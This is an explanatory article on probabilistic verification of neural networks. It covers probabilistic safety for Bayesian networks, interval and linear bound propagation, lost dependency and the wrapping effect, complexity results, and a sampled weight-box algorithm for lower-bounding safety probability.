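# Interval Width and Sample Count in the Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks

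## What does a probabilistic safety guarantee for a neural network say?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it may turn pixel values into a score for each possible label, or the positions of two aircraft into a warning. Neural network verification tries to prove, by calculation rather than testing, that the outputs stay acceptable for every input in some set. Probabilistic verification handles the case where the network's weights or inputs are random. A result might be that the probability of safe behaviour is at least 0.97, or between 0.91 and 0.94. How much assurance such a result gives depends on what was random and on whether it came from a proof or a sample.

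### Networks, input regions and safe sets

Most of the theory concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) works through a tiny network with two inputs. The input (1, 0) produces the weighted sums 5 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and a final weighted sum gives the output −5.

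A safety claim is defined by two sets. The input region T contains the inputs for which the claim must hold. It is usually a box around one example, with a separate interval for each coordinate. The safe set S contains the acceptable outputs and is usually written as a list of linear constraints, C·y + d ≥ 0, where y is the output and C and d contain constants. A classifier needs one constraint per wrong label, requiring that the right label's score minus the wrong label's score not be negative. If the output is a single number that must stay between −5 and 5, the constraints are y + 5 ≥ 0 and −y + 5 ≥ 0. For the tiny network above, the claim was that the output is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, which is false because the input (1, 0) gives a negative output.

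### Random weights or random inputs

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than the fixed weights of an ordinary trained network. Training starts from a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the data, which gives the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so practitioners approximate it, often with independent Gaussians that give each weight its own mean and standard deviation. Each draw from the posterior is a weight vector w, which defines an ordinary network f_w.

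How likely is it that a network drawn this way is safe on the whole input region? Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this quantity probabilistic safety:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ( f_w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T )

The words "for all x ∈ T" stand inside the probability, and the definition puts no distribution on the inputs. So the weights are random but the inputs are worst-case: a network with one bad input somewhere in T counts as unsafe, however small the bad spot. This is more demanding than it may look. Suppose the posterior puts probability one half on each of two networks, and each of them fails at a single input, a different one for each. At any given input the chance of a safe output is then at least one half, yet P_safe is 0. (Wicker and colleagues prove the general inequality: P_safe never exceeds the lowest chance of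 a safe output at any single input in T.)

The other problem keeps the weights fixed and makes the inputs random. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability that the output satisfies the linear constraints when the input has Gaussian noise, as from an imperfect sensor. The term "probabilistic robustness" has two meanings in this literature. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, uses it for the share of random perturbations of an input that leave the predicted label unchanged, while Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use it for P_safe.

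The random-input and worst-case readings can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. Marzari and colleagues tested a grid of 10,201 points across the input region of their small example and found that 8,951 of them, or 87.7%, violate the claim. A random grid point therefore has about a 12% chance of being safe, while the worst-case verdict is "unsafe". If only one grid point had violated the claim, the random-input figure would have been 99.99%, but the worst-case verdict would still have been "unsafe".

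The right reading depends on who or what picks the inputs. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign surroundings, where it is enough to keep the proportion of failures below a threshold. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, take the opposite view for safety-critical systems, because the inputs that fool a network often fill a negligible part of the input space and an average over that space can miss them. This objection seems decisive when an attacker is present, but much less so when the concern is sensor noise.

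In practice, a probability distribution over weights also typically has far more dimensions than one over inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that a network typically has vastly more weights than inputs. One of the networks that Wicker and colleagues verified, which gives collision warnings to aircraft, has 4 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 9 outputs. If its layers are fully connected, it has 7,177 weights and biases.

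### Safety as a mass of weights

P_safe has a second form, and the methods for Bayesian networks rest on it. Let H be the set of all weight vectors w for which f_w maps every input in T into S. Drawing a safe network and drawing a w that lies in H are the same event, so

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw,

where q is the density of the posterior. A question about the behaviour of functions has become a question about how much probability sits on one region of weight space.

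Batten and colleagues give an example of a network with two weights that computes ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)). The input region is the single point x = 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. A weight vector is unsafe if both weights are positive and their product is above 1, so the unsafe vectors lie beyond a hyperbola in one corner of the plane. H is the set of all other weight vectors. If the weights follow independent standard Gaussians, numerical integration puts about 0.052 of the probability beyond the hyperbola, so P_safe is about 0.948. H is easy to draw and integrate over directly with two weights, but nobody can do either with thousands.

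Wicker and colleagues use a regression task as their running example. They took 50 points between −4 and 4, computed y = x³ with added Gaussian noise, and trained a Bayesian neural network on the result. The input region is T = [−0.2, 0.2] and the safe set is S = [−5, 5]. Within T, x³ stays between −0.008 and 0.008, so a network violates the claim only if its output is far from the true function. P_safe is the posterior probability that the network's output stays between −5 and 5 for every input in T. It cannot rise when T is widened or fall when S is widened.

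P_safe is a probability under the posterior that training produced. If independent Gaussians approximate the true posterior poorly, a proof that P_safe is at least 0.99 is still correct for the Gaussians. It does not show that the deployed system has a 99% chance of behaving well.

### Three intervals, and two kinds of guarantee

The word "interval" has three uses in this literature, and two of them often occur in the same paper.

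A weight interval is a range of values for one weight, for example its sampled value plus or minus half a standard deviation. A weight box combines one such interval for every weight, so it represents infinitely many networks. An input interval is a range of values for one input, and these intervals make up the region T. When the inputs are random, a method may also divide the input space into many smaller boxes. A verifier propagates both kinds of interval through the network to find which outputs are possible.

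A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. Cardelli and colleagues draw weight vectors from the posterior, run a conventional verifier on each resulting network, and treat every verdict as the outcome of a coin toss with unknown bias. The share of safe verdicts estimates P_safe, and the confidence interval expresses how far off that share may be through bad luck in the draw. Nothing passes through the network as a range of weights. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, apply related statistics to ordinary predictions, and stop drawing as soon as the samples settle the decision at hand. (A weight interval of "plus or minus two standard deviations" looks just like a confidence interval on paper. It is a choice the user makes, and no estimate stands behind it.)

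Boxes give sound bounds, while confidence intervals give statistical bounds, which hold with a stated confidence. A sound bound is always correct, so if the method returns "P_safe is at least 0.90", the true value is at least 0.90. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) describes sound bounds as holding with probability 1 and statistical bounds as holding with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ > 0 beforehand. A statistical guarantee therefore involves two separate probabilities. In "with 99% confidence, P_safe lies between 0.93 and 0.95", the 99% describes the sampling procedure, and the other two figures describe the network.

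A method that samples at random can still give a bound that is certain rather than statistical. If it picks the centres of its weight boxes at random but proves each box safe, the random choice affects how tight the bound is but not whether it is true.

A sound bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it is correct but gives no information. For example, "the probability is at least 0" is a sound bound for every network. The closer a bound is to the true value, the tighter it is. In the two-weight example, the box where both weights lie between −1 and 1 is entirely safe, because no product in it exceeds 1. The box holds about 0.466 of the probability, which proves that P_safe ≥ 0.466. This bound is sound and far from vacuous, but it is not tight, since the true value is 0.948.

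Boetius and colleagues call a verification method complete if it returns either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Simple interval calculations are not complete. They may find that a safety score, which has to be at least 0, lies between −2 and 3, which neither proves nor disproves safety. An incomplete method's failure to prove safety is therefore not evidence that the network is unsafe. Branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each part again, can restore completeness but requires more computation.

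### Why nobody computes the exact value

P_safe is hard to calculate exactly because, even without probabilities, it is hard to decide whether one fixed network is safe on one input region.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study the question in the form "does some input in T lead to an output in a given target set?", with the unsafe outputs as the target. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a short certificate lets a computer check a "yes" quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them. The certificate here is a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning they receive a positive number. Once the list is given, each ReLU is either a linear function or a constant 0, so the network becomes linear, and a linear program can find an input in T that leads to an unsafe output or show that none exists for that list.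 The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible lists.

To prove hardness, Sälzer and Lange build networks that simulate logical formulas. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, and ReLUs can act as the "and", "or" and "not" gates. But a network's inputs are real numbers, and constraints on the inputs can't limit them to just the two values 0 and 1. A 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues was flawed at this point. Sälzer and Lange repair it by adding a small component that computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring the component to output 0 therefore restricts x to those two values. With this repair, a fast method for verifying networks would also give a fast method for solving 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

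The problem remains hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, although the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove NP-completeness for networks with at most four neurons per hidden layer. (They call this number the network's width, which is unrelated to the width of an interval.) The result is now standard teaching material, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes a proof.

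Strictly, NP-completeness applies to the problem of finding a bad input. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem, which is in coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that this second problem is coNP-hard even for two layers and one output. No method solves every case of either problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

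Computing a probability requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the unsafe inputs of a fixed network is #P-complete, where #P is the class of solution-counting problems. Boetius and colleagues conclude that verification with random inputs is #P-hard in general. For a Bayesian network, computing the exact value requires integrating over H, and testing whether a single point belongs to H is already the hard problem above. These worst-case results explain why the field works with bounds and estimates, though Boetius and colleagues note that they do not settle which problems are solvable in practice.

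### Interval width and sample count

A verifier that cannot find all of H can still find parts of it. It proposes a weight box, uses a fast and somewhat pessimistic calculation to try to prove that the whole box is safe, and keeps the box if the proof succeeds. The total probability inside the kept boxes, counting any overlap once, is the captured mass, which is a sound lower bound on P_safe.

The user sets the weight margin λ and the sample count N. The margin is half the width of a box in posterior standard deviations (some papers write γ), and N is the number of weight vectors drawn, each of which may serve as the centre of a box. The two-weight example shows how these settings conflict. A box around zero with λ = 1 is safe and captures 0.466 of the probability. A box with λ = 1.1 would hold 0.531, but its corner at (1.1, 1.1) has a product of 1.21, which is unsafe. The unsafe part holds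 only about 0.001 of the probability, but the verifier has to reject the entire box, so the captured probability falls to zero. Boxes with λ = 0.5 avoid the hyperbola more easily, but it takes four of them to cover the same area as the single box with λ = 1, and each needs its own proof.

Using too many narrow boxes wastes computing time, while having too few boxes pass the check leaves a gap between the bound and the true probability. The same trade-off applies to the size and number of input boxes when the inputs are random and the weights are fixed. A purely statistical guarantee uses no boxes, so the sample count alone determines how narrow the confidence interval can be.

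## How are intervals passed through a network, and why do they widen?

To prove that a weight box is safe, a verifier needs limits on the output that hold for every weight vector in the box and every input in T. It combines the input intervals with the first layer's weight intervals to get one interval for each neuron in that layer. These become the input intervals of the second layer, and so on up to the output. If the final intervals contain only outputs in S, the box is safe. However, the intervals are usually wider than necessary, and the excess tends to grow with each layer. A box can therefore fail the check even though every network in it is safe.

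### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to pass intervals through a network. Verifiers already used it for networks with fixed weights, and Wicker and colleagues adapted it to weights that vary.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. The first input z lies in [1, 3] and its weight w lies in [−1, 2]. The product w·z is linear in w when z stays put and linear in z when w stays put, so its lowest and highest values must lie at corners of the rectangle of possible pairs. The verifier computes the product at all four corners and keeps the smallest and the largest:

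lower limit = min(wᴸzᴸ, wᴸzᵁ, wᵁzᴸ, wᵁzᵁ)

upper limit = max(wᴸzᴸ, wᴸzᵁ, wᵁzᴸ, wᵁzᵁ)

where L and U mark the lower and upper ends of an interval. Here the four products are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the interval is [−3, 6].

The verifier repeats this for every input of the neuron, using the weights in one row of the weight matrix. It then adds up the lower limits and, separately, the upper limits, including those of the bias. If the second input lies in [0, 2], its weight in [0.5, 1] and the bias in [−1, −0.5], the second product lies in [0, 2] and the sum in [−4, 7.5].

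The last step is to apply the activation function. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the output interval, [0, 7.5]. The same method works for any activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid. For a single neuron whose weights and inputs vary independently, these limits are exact.

The formula is shorter when the weights are fixed. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) splits the weight matrix into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻, and computes the lower limit as W⁺·zᴸ + W⁻·zᵁ + b. The split doesn't work for a weight whose interval contains zero, because its sign differs between networks in the box.

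Four products per weight are also awkward for hardware designed to multiply whole matrices. A common alternative describes each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. Let W and R hold the centres and radii of a layer's weights, and let c and r hold those of its inputs. The weighted sums then have centre W·c, and their radius is at most

|W|·r + R·|c| + R·r

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. (The bias adds its own centre and radius.) *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) proves this bound by going through the possible interval configurations.

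The first term is the uncertainty from the inputs, and it is the only one left when the weights are fixed. The second comes from the weights and remains even if the input is a single known point. The third appears because a weight and its input can both vary at the same time, and it is small when both intervals are narrow. For the neuron above, the three terms are 1.25, 3.25 and 1.75, so most of the width comes from the weights.

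With the bias included, this form gives the neuron the interval [−5.5, 7.5], while the four-corner rule gave [−4, 7.5]. The centre-radius interval is symmetrical about W·c, but the true range of a product usually isn't. For [0, 2] times [0, 2], the centre-radius form gives [−2, 4], which is 50% wider than the true range [0, 4]. The two methods agree if either the weight or the input has radius 0.

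The centre-radius form needs only three matrix products per layer: W·c, |W|·r and R·(|c| + r). Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones. For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix is n by m, Wicker and colleagues give the computation needed to pass one box through by IBP as O(K·n·m), the same order as running the network once.

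A small change at the last layer can tighten the result with almost no extra computation. Safety usually depends on the difference between two scores, and subtracting their separate intervals can give a wider interval than necessary. If the scores are 2z and z, with z between 1 and 2, their intervals are [2, 4] and [1, 2], and subtraction gives [0, 3]. But the difference is z, which lies in [1, 2]. Wicker and colleagues therefore stop IBP at the last hidden layer, combine the safety constraint with the final weights, and bound the combination directly.

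### Lost dependency

The same kind of waste occurs inside the network, where it is harder to remove. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

y = ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x),

where x, w₁ and w₂ each lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Both products are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and y equals (w₁ − w₂)·x. The difference between the weights is at most 0.2 and x is at most 1.1, so y lies between −0.22 and 0.22.

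IBP puts each product in [0.81, 1.21]. Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−0.40, 0.40], nearly twice the true width. The difference could reach 0.40 only if the first product were 1.21, which requires x = 1.1, and the second were 0.81, which requires x = 0.9. Both products depend on the same x, so this cannot happen. IBP loses this dependency when it replaces the two hidden values with separate intervals, a problem called lost dependency.

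The widening is easiest to see with both weights fixed at 1. The output is then x − x, which is always 0, but IBP subtracts [0.9, 1.1] from itself and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. If x is fixed at 1 instead and only the weights vary, IBP returns the same interval, which is now exact because w₁ and w₂ vary independently.

In a fully connected network, each weight appears in only one product, so a wide weight interval causes no lost dependency in its own layer. But the output of the neuron that uses the weight goes to every neuron in the next layer, and from there on the verifier treats many values that depend on the same weight as if they were unrelated. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so they already lose dependency on the weights in the layer where those weights appear.

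Interval bounds can fail to prove that a safe network is safe because they lose dependencies between values. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, both between −1 and 1. The network is safe if the wrong label's score minus the right label's always stays below 0. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, so the network is safe. But IBP gives an upper limit of 0.6, so the proof fails.

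### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation (LBP) bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs and weights and passes these functions through the network. It substitutes the interval endpoints only when it needs a numerical bound. To keep the bounds linear, LBP needs linear bounds on the two nonlinear steps, which are multiplying a weight by an input and applying the activation function.

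For the product, Wicker and colleagues use the McCormick inequalities, which date from 1976. Since w is at least wᴸ and x is at least xᴸ, the product (w − wᴸ)(x − xᴸ) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound, and the same step with (wᵁ − w)(x − xᴸ) gives an upper bound:

w·x ≥ wᴸ·x + xᴸ·w − wᴸxᴸ

w·x ≤ wᵁ·x + xᴸ·w − wᵁxᴸ

Both right-hand sides are linear in w and x. The error in the first is (w − wᴸ)(x − xᴸ), so it is at most the product of the two interval widths. Halving both widths cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

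In the example, the first hidden value is at most 1.1x + 0.9w₁ − 0.99, and the second is at least 0.9x + 0.9w₂ − 0.81. Subtracting gives

y ≤ 0.2x + 0.9w₁ − 0.9w₂ − 0.18.

LBP combines the two x terms into 0.2x before substituting a number for x, so the bound cannot use two different values of x. The maximum is 0.22, at x = 1.1, w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.9. By symmetry, the lower limit is −0.22, and LBP gives the true range.

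The ReLU causes no error here because both of its inputs are always positive. It does cause error at an unstable neuron, whose input interval [l, u] contains both negative and positive values. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes the tightest convex shape around the ReLU on such an interval, a triangle. Its top edge is the line u(z − l)/(u − l), and its lower edges are 0 and z. LBP can use only one lower line, so it must choose a slope between 0 and 1. The gap between the ReLU and the top edge is largest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). For the interval [−1, 1] this is 0.5. Wider intervals therefore make more neurons unstable and enlarge the error at each one.

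If x lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and both weights are 1, the output is still always 0. But both neurons are now unstable, so LBP has to use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other. With a lower slope of 0 or 1, it returns [−0.1, 0.1], which is no better than IBP. A lower slope of one half gives [−0.05, 0.05].

| What varies | True range of y | IBP | LBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and both weights in [0.9, 1.1] | ±0.22 | ±0.40 | ±0.22 |
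| x in [0.9, 1.1], weights fixed at 1 | 0 | ±0.20 | 0 |
| Weights in [0.9, 1.1], x fixed at 1 | ±0.20 | ±0.20 | ±0.20 |
| x in [−0.1, 0.1], weights fixed at 1 | 0 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 to ±0.10 |

LBP can be looser than IBP. If w and x both lie in [−1, 1], IBP gives their product a lower bound of −1, which is exact. The first McCormick inequality gives a lower bound of −x − w − 1, which falls to −3 when both are 1. Also using a second McCormick lower bound, built from the upper ends of the intervals, would fix this. The problem mainly affects the first layer, because later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative.

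LBP is slower than IBP because each neuron's bound refers back to the inputs and to the weights of all earlier layers. Wicker and colleagues give its running time as O(K²·n·m), K times that of IBP. Constant factors also matter, since LBP took about five times as long as IBP on their aircraft collision network, which has only one hidden layer.

For one safety property they passed 10,500 weight boxes through this network. IBP took 136 seconds and gave a lower bound of 0.9739 on P_safe, while LBP took 723 seconds and gave 0.9798. The gain was larger for a second property with 9,000 boxes, where LBP raised the bound from 0.9701 to 0.9867 and cut the unproved probability from about 3.0% to 1.3%. On two easier properties both methods reached 0.9999, so LBP's extra time did not improve the bound. For the first property, IBP took about 13 milliseconds per box and LBP about 69, so IBP can check roughly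 five boxes in the time LBP takes to check one.

### The wrapping effect

In the example, a single layer with two neurons nearly doubled the width. In a deeper network, the excess width from one layer passes into the next, where it grows again. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, because the calculation wraps the true set of values in a new box at every step.

Rotating a square shows that intervals can widen even without ReLUs or uncertain weights. If both coordinates of the square lie between −1 and 1, turning it by 45 degrees produces a diamond whose corners are about 1.41 from the centre. The smallest upright box around the diamond therefore reaches ±1.41 in each coordinate. A second 45-degree turn brings the square back to ±1, but IBP rotates the box instead of the diamond and gets ±2. After eight turns, the square is back where it started, while IBP's interval for each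 coordinate has grown to ±16.

The effect gets worse with more dimensions. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks whose layers are random rotations or reflections in n dimensions. The exact output interval has a radius of about √(2n/π) however many layers there are, whereas the IBP radius is about that value raised to the number of layers. With five layers of 100 neurons each, the exact radius is about 8 and the IBP radius is over 32,000.

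Mao and colleagues give a general formula for linear networks with fixed weights. If every input has radius ε, the exact output radii are found by multiplying all the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, which gives |W₂·W₁|·ε for two layers. IBP takes absolute values first and computes |W₂|·|W₁|·ε, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel. In the earlier example with both weights at 1, the exact calculation gives 1 − 1 = 0, while IBP gives 1 + 1 = 2 and hence the interval of ±0.2.

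Tightness here is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a value of 1 means the IBP interval is exact. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and d neurons between them, the ratio of the expected radii shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500 it is 0.056, which makes the IBP interval about 18 times too wide. The ratio shrinks further with depth, by at least this factor for every two layers, so six layers with 500 neurons between them would bring it below 0.0002.

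Results for linear networks seem to apply to ReLU networks when the input region is small. Most ReLUs then stay on one side of zero, and the network behaves like a linear one with some neurons removed. Mao and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits by comparing their linear estimate of tightness with an exact calculation. The average error was at most 0.5% when the inputs moved by up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1. They kept the weights fixed, though, and a wide weight box could push many more neurons across zero.

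Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, follow the growth one layer at a time. Their "difference gain" is the average interval width in one layer divided by the average width in the layer before, both taken just before the ReLU. For a layer with n inputs per neuron and random weights centred on zero, it equals

(n/2) · (average absolute weight).

The factor of n comes from adding up the widths of all n inputs. The factor of one half comes from the ReLU, which sets everything below zero to zero and so removes half the width on average. The interval widths stay stable when the gain is 1, which requires an average absolute weight of 2/n.

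Ordinary starting weights are much larger than that. Under Xavier initialization, a standard way to choose them, a layer with n inputs per neuron has a gain of √n/4, so it widens the intervals when n is greater than 16. With 256 inputs the gain is 4, and five such layers multiply the width by 1,024. One layer in the experiments of Shi and colleagues had 32,768 inputs and a gain of 45.25.

These figures describe untrained networks, and training can change them greatly, especially when it penalises wide IBP intervals. Weight vectors drawn from an independent Gaussian posterior fall between trained and random weights, because each weight is a trained mean plus random noise. The noise probably behaves much like the random weights in the analysis.

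Uncertain weights also add width in every layer. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs, all known to be exactly 1, and each weight has a radius of 0.01. The term R·|c| then gives the weighted sum a radius of 2.56 before any input uncertainty enters. Two further layers with a gain of 4 each would turn this into roughly 41, and their own uncertain weights would widen it further. The 2.56 is not an overestimate, because the box contains a network in which all 256 weights err by the full 0.01 in the same direction. The verifier has to allow for that network even though it is very unlikely. If the weights were drawn uniformly from the box, the sum would typically be off by only about 0.09.

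### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Researchers in other fields encountered the wrapping effect first, and Krukowski and colleagues borrow two of their remedies. One is affine arithmetic, which writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For example, if A = 1 + p + 2q and B = 1 − p − 2q + s, interval arithmetic puts A + B in [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic adds the formulas first, so p and q cancel, leaving 2 + s, which lies in [1, 3].

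Linear layers with fixed weights cause no error in this scheme. At an unstable ReLU, the method replaces the function with a scaled copy of the incoming formula and adds a new unknown to cover the error. This can loosen the bounds on a single neuron. If the input is a formula with range [−1, 1], the ReLU's true range is [0, 1], but the new formula has range [−0.25, 1]. The method can still give tighter bounds in later layers, because terms shared between neurons' formulas can cancel. The amount of computation is hard to predict, because every unstable neuron adds an unknown.

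Doubleton arithmetic comes from the rigorous solution of differential equations. It stores a set of values as a centre plus two parts. The first tracks the linear dependence on the inputs, and the second holds the accumulated errors in a coordinate system that can rotate with the set. Doubleton arithmetic is also exact for linear layers, but it multiplies full matrices, which takes O(n³) time, where n is the size of the largest hidden layer.

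Krukowski and colleagues compared both methods with IBP on convolutional networks for the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for small images of digits. They chose inputs near the boundary between two labels and measured the widest output interval. They also ran each network on 1,000 random points from the input box to get a lower bound on the interval's width.

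Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave almost identical intervals, which were much narrower than those of IBP, especially for networks trained in the ordinary way. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine intervals came close to the sampled reference. IBP often returned the vacuous interval [0, 1] for a label's probability, even when the perturbation was not very large. There is little reason to prefer doubleton arithmetic to affine here, because it gave almost no improvement and was too slow for the large networks. It took unacceptably long even for the small networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

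All of these tests used fixed weights. Affine arithmetic can also handle products of two uncertain values, but each product adds an extra unknown. In the two-neuron example, each product becomes 1, plus 0.1 times the unknown for its weight, plus 0.1 times the unknown for x, plus an error of at most 0.01. When one product is subtracted from the other, the x terms cancel and the result is within ±0.22, as with LBP. In a layer with thousands of uncertain weights, the number of unknowns would grow very quickly.

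Krukowski and colleagues also control rounding errors, which most verifiers ignore. A proof that holds for real numbers can in principle fail on a computer that rounds every step, so a strictly sound program has to round lower limits down and upper limits up. Krukowski and colleagues believe their method is the first to do so, but Sosnin and colleagues point to work from 2019 that used linear bounds with interval weights for this purpose.

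The best shape for the sets depends on what the network does to them. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines recurrent models, which apply the same update repeatedly along a sequence. It compares boxes with disks, which avoid wrapping under rotation because a rotated disk is still a disk of the same size. The comparison uses the certified radius, the largest change to an input that a method can prove harmless. At a distance of 128 along the sequence, the median radius for boxes had fallen below a thousandth of its value at distance 1. For disks, the median was still at least a tenth of its distance-1 value at distance 1,024. CROWN, a widely used form of LBP, also kept at least a tenth of its radius at distance 128 on 80% or more of the documents, but a disk bound took at most a tenth as long to compute.

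### Tighter bounds when the weights vary

CROWN was designed for fixed weights. It works backwards from the output, and at each ReLU the sign of a coefficient determines whether to use the upper or the lower linear bound. If a weight's interval contains zero, the sign is unknown, so CROWN can't determine which bound to use. Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN to this case by carrying an interval for each coefficient.

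They want to know which weights a training run could produce if someone tampered with part of the data. This purpose differs from verifying Bayesian networks, but it leads to the same calculation, in which weights and inputs both lie in intervals. The extended method takes about four times as much computation as ordinary CROWN, whose complexity they give as O(K²·n³) for K layers of n neurons and n outputs. For square matrices, this is n times the figure that Wicker and colleagues give for LBP.

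Training also requires bounds on the gradients, and Sosnin and colleagues got the tightest ones from plain IBP rather than from linear bounds. One reason is that linear bounds on the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

Another approach treats each neuron as an optimization problem. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure for fixed weights, which minimizes and maximizes each neuron's weighted sum subject to the network's equations. Solvers normally relax the on/off variables for the ReLUs, so each problem becomes a linear program. Roth explains that if a relaxation treats every ReLU separately, there is a limit to how tight its bounds can be, because it ignores how neurons in the same layer vary together. Methods that relax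 several ReLUs jointly can get past this limit, but they require more computation.

When the weights vary too, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so the problems are no longer linear. Sosnin and colleagues write their version as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. This program represents the network and its training exactly, but such programs are NP-hard in general, and the researchers allowed up to an hour for each one in their experiments.

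Some looseness is unavoidable as long as the sets are boxes. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a ReLU network maps different inputs to the same output, interval analysis of it must be imprecise somewhere. Mao and colleagues show that even the best possible box can be loose. They compress high-dimensional data to k numbers with a random linear map and then expand it again, which loses nothing if the data has only k dimensions. With k = 50, the smallest box around the true result is about 5.6 times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about 32 times as wide.

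The sample count limits how much a verifier can practically tighten the intervals. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, bounding the second hidden layer by optimization means solving 512 problems, two for each neuron. With 10,000 weight boxes, this takes more than five million problems for a single input region.

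## How do sampled weight boxes give a lower bound on the probability of safety?

If a verifier proves that a set of weight boxes is safe, the probability that the weights fall in one of them is a lower bound on P_safe. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues published an algorithm that picks the boxes at random and uses IBP or LBP for the proofs. The method is sound, but an error in the code that came with the paper inflated the published probabilities.

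### The algorithm

The user supplies a trained network with an independent Gaussian posterior, an input region T, a safe set S, a sample count N and a weight margin λ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector w from the posterior.
2. Build a box around w in which weight j ranges from wⱼ − λσⱼ to wⱼ + λσⱼ, where σⱼ is that weight's posterior standard deviation.
3. Pass T and the box through the network together to get limits on the output.
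4. Keep the box if every output within those limits lies in S, and discard it otherwise.
5. After N draws, add up the probability inside the kept boxes, counting any overlap once.

In the earlier two-weight network, ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), x = 1, the weights are standard Gaussian, and outputs up to 1 count as safe. If λ = 1 and the first draw is (0.4, −0.3), the box around it spans −0.6 to 1.4 for w₁ and −1.3 to 0.7 for w₂. IBP bounds the output at 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so the algorithm keeps the box. The box around a second draw, (−0.8, 0.9), has an upper bound of 0.38, so the algorithm keeps it too. The box around a third draw, (1.2, 0.6), has a corner at (2.2, 1.6), where the output is 3.52, so the algorithm discards it even though the network at its centre is safe.

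The final figure is a lower bound on the probability of safety because the kept boxes lie inside H, the set of all safe weight vectors, wherever their centres fall. Wicker and colleagues call the random choice of centres a heuristic. They use many boxes because H may consist of several separate regions. Drawing the centres from the posterior tends to place boxes where there is more probability.

One line of the printed algorithm multiplies the margin λ by the variance of each weight, but the released code uses the standard deviation. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 and λ = 2, the printed rule gives a half-width of 0.0002 and the code gives 0.02. Both give valid boxes, but the printed rule could mislead anyone who implements it because its boxes are far smaller.

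### The probability inside one box

If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. For a box in which weight j ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ, the formula is

P(box) = ∏ⱼ ½ · [ erf((μⱼ − lⱼ) / (σⱼ√2)) − erf((μⱼ − uⱼ) / (σⱼ√2)) ],

where μⱼ is the posterior mean of weight j and erf is the error function, which standard software computes. Each factor is the chance that one Gaussian weight falls in its interval.

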